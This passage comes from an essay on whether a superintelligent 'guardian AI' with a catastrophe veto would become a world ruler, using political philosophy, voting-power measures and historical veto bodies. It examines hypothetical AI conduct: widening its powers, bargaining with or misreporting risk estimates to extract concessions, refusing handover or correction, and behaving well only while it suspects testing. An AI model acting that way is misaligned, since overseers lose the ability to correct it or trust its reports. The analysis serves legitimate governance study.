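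One might object that this makes singletons far too common. If all the world's governments agreed, they could set everyone's taxes and redraw every border, so we would already live in a singleton.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers a similar objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. He distinguishes what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent will come into being. Today's governments might one day form an agent that could control the world, but they haven't yet. A guardian AI that relies on interdiction already exists and has the means to control the world, so we can count its unused power without treating every possible alliance as a ruler.

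One argument for counting only the control an AI actually exercises rests on why Bostrom finds the concept useful: a species that can solve global coordination problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that can't. Suppose a guardian AI only ever uses its strength to prevent extinction. States will still compete over trade, taxes and influence much as they do now, and most coordination problems will remain, so this world will develop very differently from a world republic.

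On this reading, restraint matters, but an AI can control something without visibly intervening. If no government has planned an invasion for 50 years because each knows the AI would stop it, the AI has a great deal of control over borders. To judge what it controls, we have to ask what people would have done without it. Taxes are outside its control only if governments set them without worrying about its reaction. If governments cut research budgets to avoid a veto, its influence has spread to public spending.

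The choice of reading also affects how a designer can avoid creating a singleton. If being able to exert control is enough to make an AI a singleton, the designer can only give the AI less power or put someone above it. If the AI must actually exert that control, giving it narrow aims could be enough, provided they stay narrow.

The table applies both readings to the proposals and adds another of Tegmark's scenarios, the Benevolent Dictator, as a clear case. Conn describes it as an AI that runs society under strict rules, and says that everyone knows this and most people think it is a good thing.

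| Proposal | Who has the last word | Major features controlled in fact | Singleton if ability counts? | Singleton if only control in fact counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent Dictator | The AI | Society as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Sysop | The AI | Use of force and division of the Solar System's resources | Yes | Yes, because it allocates resources as well as blocking harm |
| AI Nanny | The AI, for up to 200 years | Technology and much of the supply of goods | Yes, until the handover | Yes, until the handover |
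| Protector God | The AI, in secret | Major historical events and the pace of technology | Yes | Yes, although many people doubt that it exists |
| Narrow AI Nanny | The state that owns it | Dangerous weapons, AI research and whatever else the state chooses | Yes, with the state at the top | Yes, with the state at the top |
| Night-watchman ASI | The AI, unless the major powers agree to change or retire it | Use of force between states, claims to space and the ceiling on AI | Yes, unless the power to retire it puts the major powers above it | Probably, unless control of taxes is essential |
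| Gatekeeper | The AI, on superintelligence | The ceiling on AI | Yes, if it can defeat any state that resists | Probably not, because it leaves war, taxes and most territory alone |
| Guardian AI using interdiction | The AI, on catastrophe | Whatever it regularly blocks, perhaps including space settlement | Yes | Yes if it keeps space closed or permanently limits technology, otherwise doubtful |
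| Guardian AI withholding consent | The people who enforce its decisions | None without their help | No | No, though the enforcers might form one |
| Guardian AI using refusal | Anyone who can do without it | Only what nobody else can build | No, while it lacks the means to stop others | Usually not, unless the whole economy depends on it |

The choice of reading matters most for the Gatekeeper and for a guardian AI that uses interdiction, because both have the power of a singleton but might use it on only one issue. The choice hardly matters for the Sysop, the AI Nanny or the Protector God, since they use their power widely.

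### Nozick's protection company

Nozick shows how an organisation with a narrow job can become a state without intending to. He starts with people who have no government and hire companies to protect them. In each area, one company or a closely linked group becomes dominant. Some people remain independent and punish wrongdoers themselves, perhaps using an unreliable method such as reading tea leaves to decide who is guilty.

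The company's clients don't want anyone to punish them on the evidence of tea leaves, so the company forbids others to use methods on them that it considers unreliable or unfair. Everyone has the right to resist a dangerous procedure, so the company claims no special right. But when people disagree about which procedures are dangerous, only the company is strong enough to enforce its opinion, and Nozick writes that it "alone is in a position to act solely by its own lights."

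Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly. The company owes the independents compensation because it has taken away their means of defending themselves, and the cheapest compensation is usually to protect them against its own clients. Nozick concludes that the company is a state, because it now has a monopoly on judging who may use force and offers some protection to everyone in the area.

A guardian AI is in a similar position, with disputed physics in place of the tea leaves. It can say that anybody may prevent human extinction. But when its forecast differs from that of the sixty members who voted for the probes, only the AI can act on its forecast. It also protects everyone, because it can't prevent extinction for only some people.

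The duty to compensate could give the AI a reason to raise money. Nozick argues that people who forbid an epileptic to drive should cover the extra cost of taking taxis. By the same principle, the AI might owe something to settlers if the expedition it blocked would have been harmless. The night watchman might earn the money by taking part in the world economy, but a guardian AI with no business of its own might have to collect taxes.

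A supporter can reply that a state is not necessarily a singleton, and that the AI's monopoly is much smaller than the company's. Governments would keep their police, courts and armies, and the AI would ignore ordinary murders. This is a fair point about daily life but a less convincing one about the highest level of decision-making, because governments could use their armies only in ways the AI did not judge catastrophic.

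Nozick's own book contains a better reply. He argues that the company may not forbid others to join or strengthen a rival just because the rival might one day overpower it. He compares two threats from a neighbouring country. If the neighbour has started a countdown on a device with some chance of conquering you, you may attack in self-defence, even if the chance is small. You may not attack merely because the neighbour is building up its army, even if the chance of eventual conquest is the same. The difference is that the army will do harm only if the neighbour later makes another wrong decision, while the countdown will finish without any further decision.

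This principle would let a guardian AI stop the probes if launching them began a process nobody could call back. It would also let the AI stop people from building a superintelligence whose behaviour they couldn't predict, since that is much like starting the countdown. But it would not let the AI ban a second superintelligence known to be harmless merely because it might someday challenge the first, and a permanent veto by interdiction requires that ban.

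Nozick's argument supports the claim that a narrow enforcer can become a state, but it does not show that the enforcer has a right to stay supreme. The lack of such a right is an objection to the AI's conduct, but an AI that wrongly suppressed every rival would still be a singleton.

Libertarianism.org's guide to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes another reply, from the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that competing companies could suppress criminal ones without forming a state, as long as none of them had a monopoly on force. Several independent guardians might prevent catastrophes in the same way. But Nozick treats companies that settle their disputes through a common system as essentially one agency, so the guardians would have to remain separate even when they disagreed about a launch.

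### Pettit's master who never interferes

Rost's point about unused power comes from Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In Pettit's account, someone dominates you in a choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about the government but never does. The worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it. A slave with an indulgent master is in the same position.

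Pettit's example of lifeguards is especially close to a catastrophe veto. A local council hires them to carry out a few set plans, such as rescuing swimmers who get cramp or are swept out to sea. They would dominate people on the beach if they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A guardian AI that decides for itself what counts as a catastrophe has that kind of power.

A designer might give the AI a short, fixed list of forbidden acts, making it like lifeguards with only a few plans. Pettit uses a similar idea to explain how a whole people can restrain its government without becoming a new master. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. A superintelligence, however, could easily make a new plan, so a fixed list limits it only if something prevents it from acting outside the list.

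Pettit also identifies three powers through which a state can dominate its citizens: the power to keep them inside its borders, to treat some of them differently from others, and to choose laws regardless of what they think. An AI that blocks all settlement of space has the first power over all humanity. If it can allow American probes and stop similar ones from Singapore, it has the second. If it alone decides what counts as catastrophic, it has the third.

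This supports the view that unused power matters, but domination isn't enough to make a singleton. Employers can dominate workers, and Pettit thinks even a mugger can briefly dominate a victim, but neither rules the world. A guardian AI would be a singleton on these grounds only if it could dominate everyone, including governments, and nobody could dominate it.

Some philosophers do not accept that unused power makes people less free. *Freedom and Actual Interference* defends the view that freedom depends on how much interference actually takes place, and points out that a law can interfere with one action while preventing greater interference overall. On that view, an AI that saves everyone's life by stopping one launch has made people much freer. Kolodny objects to domination for a different reason, which is that it ranks one person below another. He thinks it makes no sense to rank a person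 below a collective or artificial body, so on his view a guardian AI could not be anybody's superior, although people who controlled it could be.

One can accept most of Pettit's theory and still make a more limited reply. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects people's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving home. These must be liberties that everyone can enjoy at the same time. The freedom to do things that might kill everybody else does not qualify, so banning them takes away no basic liberty.

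This defends the ban well, but it does not justify all the power behind it. An AI with enough robots to stop every launch could probably also stop people from speaking or moving house. Pettit wants laws or social pressure strong enough that people have no good reason to fear those who could interfere. He does not regard goodwill as a substitute, and the assembly is relying on goodwill if only the AI's own aims restrain it.

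### In charge of the world, but also really chill

A commenter on Neyman's post objects more bluntly. They struggle to believe in an AI that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill", and cannot see how it could have a light touch in the ways that matter. They see the plan as mostly mass disempowerment and lock-in, even if its aims are noble.

An AI can be both in charge and chill, because being in charge means having power and being chill means using it rarely, as Bostrom's nearly undetectable enforcer does. The commenter's doubt is more serious if it concerns the few decisions the AI does make. The guardian AI in the example has overruled the assembly only once, but that vote would have begun the settlement of the galaxy. Any catastrophe veto will have the same pattern, because it applies only to decisions with enormous and irreversible consequences. People can therefore govern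 themselves freely on nearly everything and still lose the final say on the choices that matter most to their future.

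## Whether the veto stays within its limits

A narrow veto leaves people free to govern themselves only as long as it stays narrow. A guardian AI might exceed its limits because its goals change, because it interprets the same goal more and more broadly, or because people start offering it concessions in return for its consent. Supporters of a narrow veto have better answers to the risk of changing goals than to the other two.

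### Why an AI might not want more power

Bostrom warns against expecting every singleton to expand as bureaucracies do. Officials who run bigger departments usually get better pay and more respect, which helps explain why departments grow. Goertzel argues that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. People have many desires that conflict with their duties, whereas an AI built around a fixed set of goals would have no reason to replace them with selfish ones. If he is right, Bostrom's warning applies well to a guardian AI.

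Forethought lists what changes people's values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Responding to these probably helped our ancestors survive. An AI need not grow hungry or old, and its designers might make it indifferent to what others think of it, but it would still have to learn new facts.

Goertzel had in mind a system with an explicit list of goals. He concedes that it might be harder to make a nanny out of a system whose designers don't understand well how it works. This matters more now than in 2011, because today's leading models learn their behaviour from data and nobody fully understands them. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raises the related problem of emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in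 many others. The reader infers that an AI trained as a night watchman would pick up other values too, so nobody could rely on it to be politically neutral.

Even an AI with no ambition could widen its role because it thought its job required this. For example, it might suppress harmless rivals to protect its veto.

### Keeping a goal the same for centuries

Suppose the designers do give the AI the right goal. Storing it is the easy part. Error-correcting codes can preserve digital information almost perfectly. Forethought suggests storing the goal as a mind, either an AI or a digital copy of a person, because a mind can apply a rule to situations that its authors never imagined. An institution could then guard against drift as follows:

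1. It keeps a copy of the original AI that has never done any work and so has had no chance to change.
2. When a new or very important case comes up, it starts several fresh copies and tells them the facts in different orders.
3. The copies discuss the case and vote. If their verdicts depend on the order in which they heard the facts, something has gone wrong.
4. Less experienced copies supervise the AIs that do the daily work, and the institution often resets those AIs to an earlier, well-tested state.

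Voting removes random errors effectively. If each copy independently misjudged one case in 100, a majority of five would be wrong in only about one case in 100,000. But copies of one AI will share many of their mistakes, and voting does not correct those.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. It adds that an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction need not settle every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all flagrant violations and rarely interferes with normal life. A guardian AI could have the same leeway, since it would not need a subtle definition of catastrophe to recognise an engineered plague.

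Over centuries, however, the wording of a goal can stop expressing what the goal was meant to. Suppose the AI's stored goal defines human extinction as the death of the last biological human. Over several hundred years, most people choose to upload their minds into computers, and then the last few thousand want to follow. An AI whose goal had not drifted would forbid them to upload. If the AI instead revised its idea of a human being to include uploads, it might later accept machines that only imitate people and have no experiences. Error correction can't help here because both readings start from the same correctly preserved words. Forethought recognises the difficulty and says that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the goal.

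An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AIs from hearing any argument that might cause it. Forethought describes the extreme version, in which the institution halts progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology, worldwide. This would defeat the purpose of a guardian AI, which is to keep people safe while they do philosophy. The AI could instead shield only itself and let the assembly go on arguing. But after 300 years of reflection, the assembly's reasons for launching the probes might be the same arguments that the AI had refused to hear.

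### Formal definitions of harm

A designer could try to remove the need for interpretation by defining harm mathematically. Another reader of Neyman's post points to the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple's work on "boundaries". In 2022, Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had considered a proposal very similar to the night watchman, under essentially the same name.

A boundary in this sense is whatever separates a living thing or a group from its surroundings and lets it control what comes in. Cell membranes, skin, house walls and national borders are examples. Harm then means crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is inside. Murder, infection and invasion count as harm, but outcompeting or offending people does not. The hope is that a short list of such conditions, precise enough for a computer to check against a model of the world, would prevent extinction without requiring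 anyone to write down all human values. Dalrymple calls the claim that a suitable list exists the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

This would narrow the veto considerably, because a foolish school policy or an unfair trade deal crosses no boundary. It would help less with the probes, because launching them crosses a boundary only if it causes vacuum decay, and the AI still has to estimate how likely that is. If the limit is a risk of one in a million, and the assembly's physicists estimate one in ten million while the AI estimates one in 100,000, the definition doesn't resolve their disagreement.

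The definition also assumes that people agree where the boundaries are. Another reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence, and sees the same problem between countries. A formal rule can forbid crossing a border without consent, but somebody has to decide whether there is a border between China and Taiwan.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

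That question has no neutral answer. If the AI lets Chinese police officers land in Taiwan to make arrests, it treats the island as part of China, and if it stops them, it treats Taiwan as a separate country. The same reader imagines a state that begins a genocide against a regional minority, which then tries to secede. Troops from a neighbouring country might be invading a sovereign state or defending a new one, depending on when a region becomes a country. A night watchman that prevents both genocide and invasion would have to decide when that happens.

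Propaganda is an even harder case. Another reader worries about a superintelligence under American or Chinese control trying to disrupt the other country's culture. The night watchman could stop it, but would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and the reader fears that getting this slightly wrong might itself cause lock-in. The night watchman would also have to judge whether campaigns to abolish its own powers were legitimate.

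A guardian AI with only a catastrophe veto can ignore these disputes as long as they don't threaten extinction. But suppose that one Taiwan crisis in 1,000 leads to a nuclear war, and that one such war in 100 kills everyone. Each crisis then carries a one in 100,000 risk of extinction. An AI that acts only on risks above one in 10,000 would stay out, but one that acts on any risk above one in a million would have to supervise a good deal of foreign policy. The AI's power may depend more on this threshold than on the veto being limited to extinction.

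Making the veto permanent pushes that number down, because small risks add up over time. If people take 100 decisions a year that each carry a risk of catastrophe just under one in a million, they take a million decisions in 10,000 years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. An AI responsible for safety over that whole period would have good reason to block smaller risks, and so more of what people do. People could fix the limit in advance and forbid the AI to lower it, but they would then have to accept the accumulated risk.

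The night-watchman proposal shows how easily a narrow job grows, even at the design stage. Neyman starts from peacekeeping, but the full list of duties extends to space claims, authoritarian regimes and unfair negotiation. Each addition is sensible, because the proposal also aims to protect the value of the long-term future, and almost any irreversible bad decision could reduce that value. Neyman wanted a limited AI and still arrived at this list in one week, so a superintelligence reasoning from the same aim for centuries could add many more duties.

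Neyman suggests several ways to resolve disputes, one of which is for the AI to do whatever a fair bargain between the world powers would produce, with each country weighted by its share of world power. If China's share doubled, the correct reading of the rule on Taiwan might change even though nobody had amended it.

### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

An AI that reads its rule correctly might still gain influence over what people do, as well as over what they may not do. The sociologist James Coleman separated these two kinds of power in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which studies the power that formal rules give voters, regardless of how they behave. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) sets out Coleman's measures and defends them against economists who treat them as copies of other indices.

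If a body has *n* members who vote yes or no, there are 2^*n* possible outcomes. Call the number of outcomes in which the measure passes *w*. A member's swings, *s*, are the passing outcomes that would fail if that member changed sides. Coleman's measures are:

- the body's power to act, *w*/2^*n*, the share of all outcomes in which a measure passes;
- a member's power to prevent action, *s*/*w*, the share of passing outcomes that the member could turn into failures;
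- a member's power to initiate action, *s*/(2^*n* − *w*), the share of failing outcomes that the member could turn into successes.

In a group of five ordinary members and one veto-holder, a measure might need the votes of the veto-holder and at least three of the five. The six can vote in 64 ways. The measure passes in 16 of them, 10 with three ordinary members in favour, 5 with four and 1 with all five, and fails in the other 48. The veto-holder could defeat the measure in all 16, so its power to prevent is 16/16 = 1 and its power to initiate is 16/48 = 1/3. An ordinary member's vote changes the result only when the veto-holder and exactly two of the other four ordinary members are in favour, which happens in six ways. An ordinary member's power to prevent is therefore 6/16 = 3/8, and their power to initiate is 6/48 = 1/8.

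| Voter | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|
| One of five members deciding by majority, with no veto-holder | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| One of the same five after a veto-holder joins | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| The veto-holder | 1 | 1/3 |
| A dictator | 1 | 1 |

Adding the veto-holder does not change the members' power to block one another, but it cuts their power to get anything done by two-thirds. The power of the body as a whole to act falls from a half to a quarter.

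Leech stresses that a member with a complete veto isn't a dictator, since its power to initiate may be small. The one-third in the example means only that a third of the proposals that fail would pass if the veto-holder agreed to them. The veto-holder can't pass anything alone. But its advantage over each ordinary member grows with the size of the body. In an assembly of a hundred, where a proposal needs 51 votes and the AI's consent, the AI still scores 1 for power to prevent and about 0.3 for power to initiate, nearly twelve times as much as an ordinary member on either measure.

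These figures are calculated as if every outcome were equally likely, because they measure what the rules allow. They also apply only to votes that need the AI's consent. A guardian AI has no vote on schools or taxes, so it scores zero there for both kinds of power. A supporter of the narrow veto can fairly cite Coleman's measures as evidence that forbidding differs from directing.

### Bargaining over consent

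The measures exclude bargaining by design. Coleman thought collective decisions usually have fixed consequences for each member, so there is no prize to divide. But when a body votes on many things, its members can trade one decision for another.

An AI could use a veto over catastrophes to gain a say over research policy, even without a selfish motive. Suppose the assembly wants a fusion programme that it values at 100 and the AI considers safe. The AI would also like the assembly to close an institute that does slightly worrying physics. The assembly values the institute at 30, and its work isn't dangerous enough to veto. If the AI withholds its consent to the fusion programme until the institute closes, the assembly can have 100 − 30 = 70 or nothing, so it closes the institute. The AI could demand anything that would leave the assembly worse off by less than 100.

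A person in the AI's place might be bluffing, because people usually lose something when a useful project fails. An AI that cares only about catastrophe loses nothing if the fusion programme never happens, and it can wait for decades. The single-mindedness that is supposed to keep it narrow therefore also strengthens its bargaining position. People might also start the bargaining. A government could offer to accept more surveillance in return for permission to launch, or offer the AI new resources to block a rival's project.

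A credible commitment would prevent this. If the AI has bound itself to approve every plan below a published level of risk, whatever else the assembly does, the assembly has no reason to offer it anything. The commitment works only if people can tell when the AI breaks it and the AI can't revise it later. A reader of Neyman's post thinks AI might make such commitments much easier, but doubts that this would achieve much. The reader argues that countries can already bind themselves strongly and mostly don't know what they want to commit to. Deciding what to commit to is simpler for the guardian AI than in most treaties, because the promise it needs to make is short.

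It is harder to ensure that the AI keeps its promise honestly. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the AI privately estimates the risk of the fusion programme at one in ten million. It could announce an estimate of one in 500,000 and suggest that closing the institute would bring the total risk back under the limit. Only someone able to check the estimate could distinguish this from sincere caution.

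People also can't simply forbid the AI to attach conditions. A plan that is too dangerous as it stands may be safe with one change, and an AI that could say so would block fewer plans. A reasonable commitment would allow only conditions that make the plan itself safer. This still leaves a large loophole, because the AI might agree to the probes on condition that each carries a copy of itself, as in Forethought's nightwatchman scheme. That condition would make the probes safer, but it would also extend the AI's rule to every settled star.

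The effect of a refusal also depends on what happens when nobody agrees. In October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution at the UN Security Council that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended a 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there in April 2027 (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, also failed, with three votes in favour. The mandate then ran out, so the mission that Russia wanted to keep ended six months earlier than the Americans had proposed.

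When the guardian AI refuses a launch, the probes stay on the ground and nothing else changes. But if a law had to be renewed every ten years with the AI's consent, the AI could abolish it by withholding consent. A designer who wants the AI to have only the power to forbid should therefore ensure that a refusal leaves existing arrangements in place.

### The UN Security Council

The UN's founders gave a veto to China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States because those powers would not have joined without one. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how the American senator Tom Connally told the 1945 conference that delegates could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

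*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes by the permanent members up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two from private meetings because the official records do not identify who cast them. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 156 of the 320 and the United States for 94. Sixty blocked countries from joining the UN, which had nothing directly to do with keeping the peace. More vetoes have followed, including the one on Western Sahara and China and Russia's veto of an expert panel on Iran sanctions, covered in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

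On Coleman's measures, the permanent members of the Security Council have almost no power to initiate action. Since 1965 a proposal has needed nine of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members. If we treat every vote as a yes or a no, a proposal passes in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes. A permanent member therefore scores 1 for power to prevent action and less than 0.03 for power to initiate it. Coleman found that the original Council was already nearly immobilised and that enlarging it weakened it further.

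These numbers leave out much of the veto's influence. Security Council Report describes a "pocket veto", in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from coming to a vote or forces its sponsors to rewrite it. Such threats leave few written traces, but they helped prevent meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Permanent members have also used them to shape texts they could not pass on their own.

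The Charter also limits the veto by requiring a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. Nobody can force a permanent member to abstain, and its fellow members have reason not to object, since they may want to vote in a dispute of their own.

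Yet Britain and France have cast no vetoes since 1990. A holder can leave a veto unused for decades without formally giving it up.

### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran's Guardian Council has twelve members. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Guardian Council*, the supreme leader appoints six theologians, and parliament elects six jurists from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints. The Council can block laws that conflict with Islam or the constitution, and it supervises elections under Article 99 of the constitution.

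For about a decade, Iran's Guardian Council mostly monitored elections. According to Peace Mark, other officials approved or rejected candidates, and the Council looked into a rejection only if someone complained. In 1991 a Council member who headed its election committee asked the Council what "supervision" meant. The Council replied on 22 May that this supervision included the right to make binding interventions, according to Iran Data Portal's *Interpretation of Article 99*. Impact Iran notes that the opinion covers the approval and rejection of candidates. The Council could settle the matter itself because Article 98 makes it the interpreter of the constitution.

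Parliament tried to reverse some of this before the 2004 elections. Human Rights Watch describes a bill that would have required the Council to reinstate disqualified candidates unless legal documents supported their exclusion. The Council vetoed the bill. In 2016, the Council's spokesman announced that it could keep supervising members of parliament throughout their terms (Al-Monitor, 2016).

By 2024, the Guardian Council's power to supervise Iran's elections had become a power to decide who could run. The Iran Primer's *Candidates* records that the Council approved six of the 80 people who registered for that year's presidential election and accepted no appeals. Those it rejected included a former president and a former speaker of parliament. Five of the six approved candidates were conservatives, yet voters elected Masoud Pezeshkian, the only reformist. The Council had ruled out 74 possible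 winners without choosing the winner itself. A guardian AI that rejected four out of five plans for space would have the same kind of influence.

### The Roman tribunes and Augustus

In the Roman Republic, the tribunes of the plebs could veto the acts of other officials, the Senate and one another. Ten held office at a time, each for one year, and their power did not extend far beyond the city. They used the veto to direct what others did as well as to block it. In 133 BC, according to Plutarch, the tribune Tiberius Gracchus banned all public business and sealed the treasury until the people voted on his land reform.

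In 23 BC Augustus received the tribunes' power for life without holding the office. In the *Res Gestae*, his record of his reign, he writes that he was in his 37th year of holding that power. Tacitus thought he chose the title to stand above everyone else without calling himself king or dictator.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tribunes' power was never only a veto. They could also propose laws, and Augustus did so. He also commanded most of the army and would have ruled Rome even without a veto. The biggest changes were that the power no longer passed to someone else each year and that its new holder had his own soldiers.

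### What carries over to an AI

Much of this history came from motives that a guardian AI might not have. Permanent members of the Security Council protect their allies and their own conduct, the Guardian Council favoured one political camp, and Augustus wanted to rule. If the AI has no allies, faction or ambition, the record of these institutions is weak evidence of how often it would abuse its veto.

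Human vetoes don't always grow, either. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708, although the power still exists. Her successors could not easily have defied Parliament, which controlled their money and, in effect, their army.

Iran's experience applies better to an AI, because it depends more on the rules than on the people. A body that interprets its own powers can widen them without amending anything, and if it can also veto new laws, it can block attempts to reverse the change. This is true even if it interprets its powers sincerely. An AI could do the same if it judged for itself what counts as a catastrophe and then treated a law to limit its veto as one.

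The pocket veto also applies to an AI, since it depends on what other people expect. Scientists who know the AI might block an experiment may never propose it. Governments have neglected the Charter's abstention rule, which suggests that a written limit achieves little if only the veto's holder can enforce it. An AI could follow such a rule more faithfully than governments do, but people would then be relying on the AI's design rather than on the rule.

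Even Augustus needed soldiers who would follow him, whereas an AI that relies on interdiction would have no such constraint.

### Checking the AI before installation

Before giving the AI a permanent veto, people could test how it interprets its rule by asking it to judge a thousand past decisions, including the first atomic test in 1945, large particle accelerators, vaccine research, wars and ordinary laws. If it would have blocked 200 of them, its idea of catastrophe is too broad. The test is easy to run and useful for cases that people understand, but they would learn less from it about cases like the probes, where nobody can tell whether the AI is right.

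Forethought also suggests putting an AI through many simulated emergencies designed to bring out bad behaviour, and perhaps reading its thoughts directly. If the AI will apply its veto rule 10,000 times, and people want a 99 per cent chance that it never oversteps, its chance of overstepping each time must be no more than about one in a million. They would need roughly 3 million realistic tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone.

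Those tests are informative only if the AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models often suspect they are being tested, as do other reports from late 2026. An AI with that suspicion might behave well for years after it was installed, in case the test was still going on. After a century in charge of every launch site, it would have little reason to think it was still being tested, and its behavior might change.

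Goertzel recommends getting a feel for an AI Nanny before giving it much power. He admits that nobody can specify its goals perfectly, so he would also give it the goal of keeping an open mind about whether it has misread them. The AI might misread that goal too. A trial with a limited veto could show that an AI reads its rule too broadly or demands concessions. But people could still overrule the AI during the trial, so they would not see how it behaves when they can't.

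## Ways to limit, share or end the veto

A trial can't show how a guardian AI will behave once nobody can overrule it, so many designers try to make sure that somebody always can. Some give the AI a time limit or divide its job among several systems. Others do without a guardian and leave the veto with governments. Readers can compare these designs by asking who can override the veto-holder and what happens if it refuses to give way.

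### A fixed term

Goertzel chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He thinks a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable, so he limits the Nanny's term to 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary.

Even if the Nanny left on time, the successors of the sixty members who voted for the probes might not be able to launch them in year 201. The Nanny hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI, which might block the launch for its own reasons. The Nanny would also have a great deal of influence over what replaced it, because people would have to build the new AI while the Nanny supervised their laboratories, and it has orders to suppress any technology that threatens its goals.

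Nobody could force the AI Nanny to hand over control if it refused. Goertzel expects it to keep its original goals, which include the handover. When a critic asks what happens if people find a mistake in those goals and the Nanny won't let them correct it, Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

Later suggestions replace the handover with a sunset clause, under which the guardian's powers would lapse at the end of each term unless people renewed them. People could also choose a different AI. If the guardian learned nothing new in office, it would at least still be the AI that people had approved. But it would be seeking renewal from voters it had watched for years, and it would know what might persuade each of them. It could also ignore the result if it relied on interdiction.

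### Retirement by the major powers

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman wants amending or retiring the AI to be difficult and to require a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman would not name the United States and China in the rule, because they may no longer be important in 10 or 100 years. Living under such a rule would then be like living under an old treaty that still gave significant power to the Vatican. But without named states, somebody has to decide which ones count as major powers, and if the AI decides, it chooses who can amend or retire it.

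Requiring consensus also lets any major power block the AI's retirement. If there are five major powers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring retirement, the chance that all five agree is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A weak state that the AI protects from a strong neighbour might never agree. But if every major power became a dictatorship, their governments might all want to retire an AI whose duties include preventing AI-enforced authoritarianism.

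If the AI disagrees that the powers have followed the agreed procedure, the powers cannot enforce their view. Neyman relies on checks made before installation. The powers would first agree on a written list of duties, then inspect the training closely enough to be sure that nobody had hidden a back door. Neyman thinks it is reasonable to hope for about half of this, with the powers mostly but not entirely trusting the process.

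### American and Chinese guardians

If the United States and China could not trust a single system, they might each build their own. In Neyman's sketch, the Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies, and the American one oversees the rest of the world. The post leaves open what happens if the American system tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tries to block the intervention.

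Dividing the world by territory works badly for the assembly's probes because the more lenient guardian can decide for everyone. Suppose there are launch sites in Texas and Kazakhstan, and only the Chinese guardian considers the plan catastrophic. It stops the launch in Texas, but the probes in Kazakhstan leave, and if they cause vacuum decay, Texas is no safer than anywhere else.

The two countries could instead let either guardian block a launch anywhere, or require both to agree before blocking one. Suppose each guardian lets through 1 in 1,000 dangerous plans and wrongly blocks 1 in 100 safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

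| Rule | Dangerous plans that get through | Safe plans wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two can block | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Both must agree to block | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

If two AI guardians share the veto, someone who mainly fears extinction will let either one block an action, even though this makes the veto wider. Requiring both to agree suits someone who mainly fears an overbearing AI, but it lets more disasters through. The difference between the two rules would probably be smaller in practice, because AIs trained on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

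Each guardian can restrain the other only while they are about equally strong. Peterson and colleagues see a similar danger in their plan for a shared active shield. They "see no simple answer" to the fear that one party will be ready first and attack the others.

### Separate dangers and separate functions

If each danger has its own guardian, somebody must decide which one is responsible for a case that fits none of their descriptions, such as the probes. The guardian against unsafe AI would also have power over the other guardians, because they are all AIs. If the biology guardian began to block harmless vaccine research, the AI guardian might declare it unsafe and shut it down. That is a useful check, but none of the others could do the same to the AI guardian.

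Neyman also suggests copying the three branches of the American government. One system would decide what to do to keep the peace, a second would check whether the decision was within the night watchman's powers, and a third would carry it out. In the example, the first system decides to block the launch. If the second finds that the risk is below the published limit, the third does nothing and the probes leave.

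Splitting the guardian into three systems makes it harder for it to widen its own powers by reinterpreting them, as Iran's Guardian Council did. But only the third system has robots and weapons, and if it acts without an order, the other two can't stop it. Designers could make the robots work only with codes from all three systems, but then a failure in any one system would stop the robots from responding to an emergency. If each system independently failed in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, the guardian as a whole would fail in about 3.

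Peterson and colleagues would go further and have many watchers watch one another. If one malfunctioned, the others would immediately take physical action against it, so a watcher that refused to give way would be opposed by all the rest. They argue that people who can control the first powerful AI by choosing its goal could use the same ability to set up many AIs that serve different ends, none of which could dominate. In their view, designers who look for a perfectly benevolent AI repeat an old mistake of political philosophers, who spent centuries asking who should rule before asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

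### When several guardians count as one

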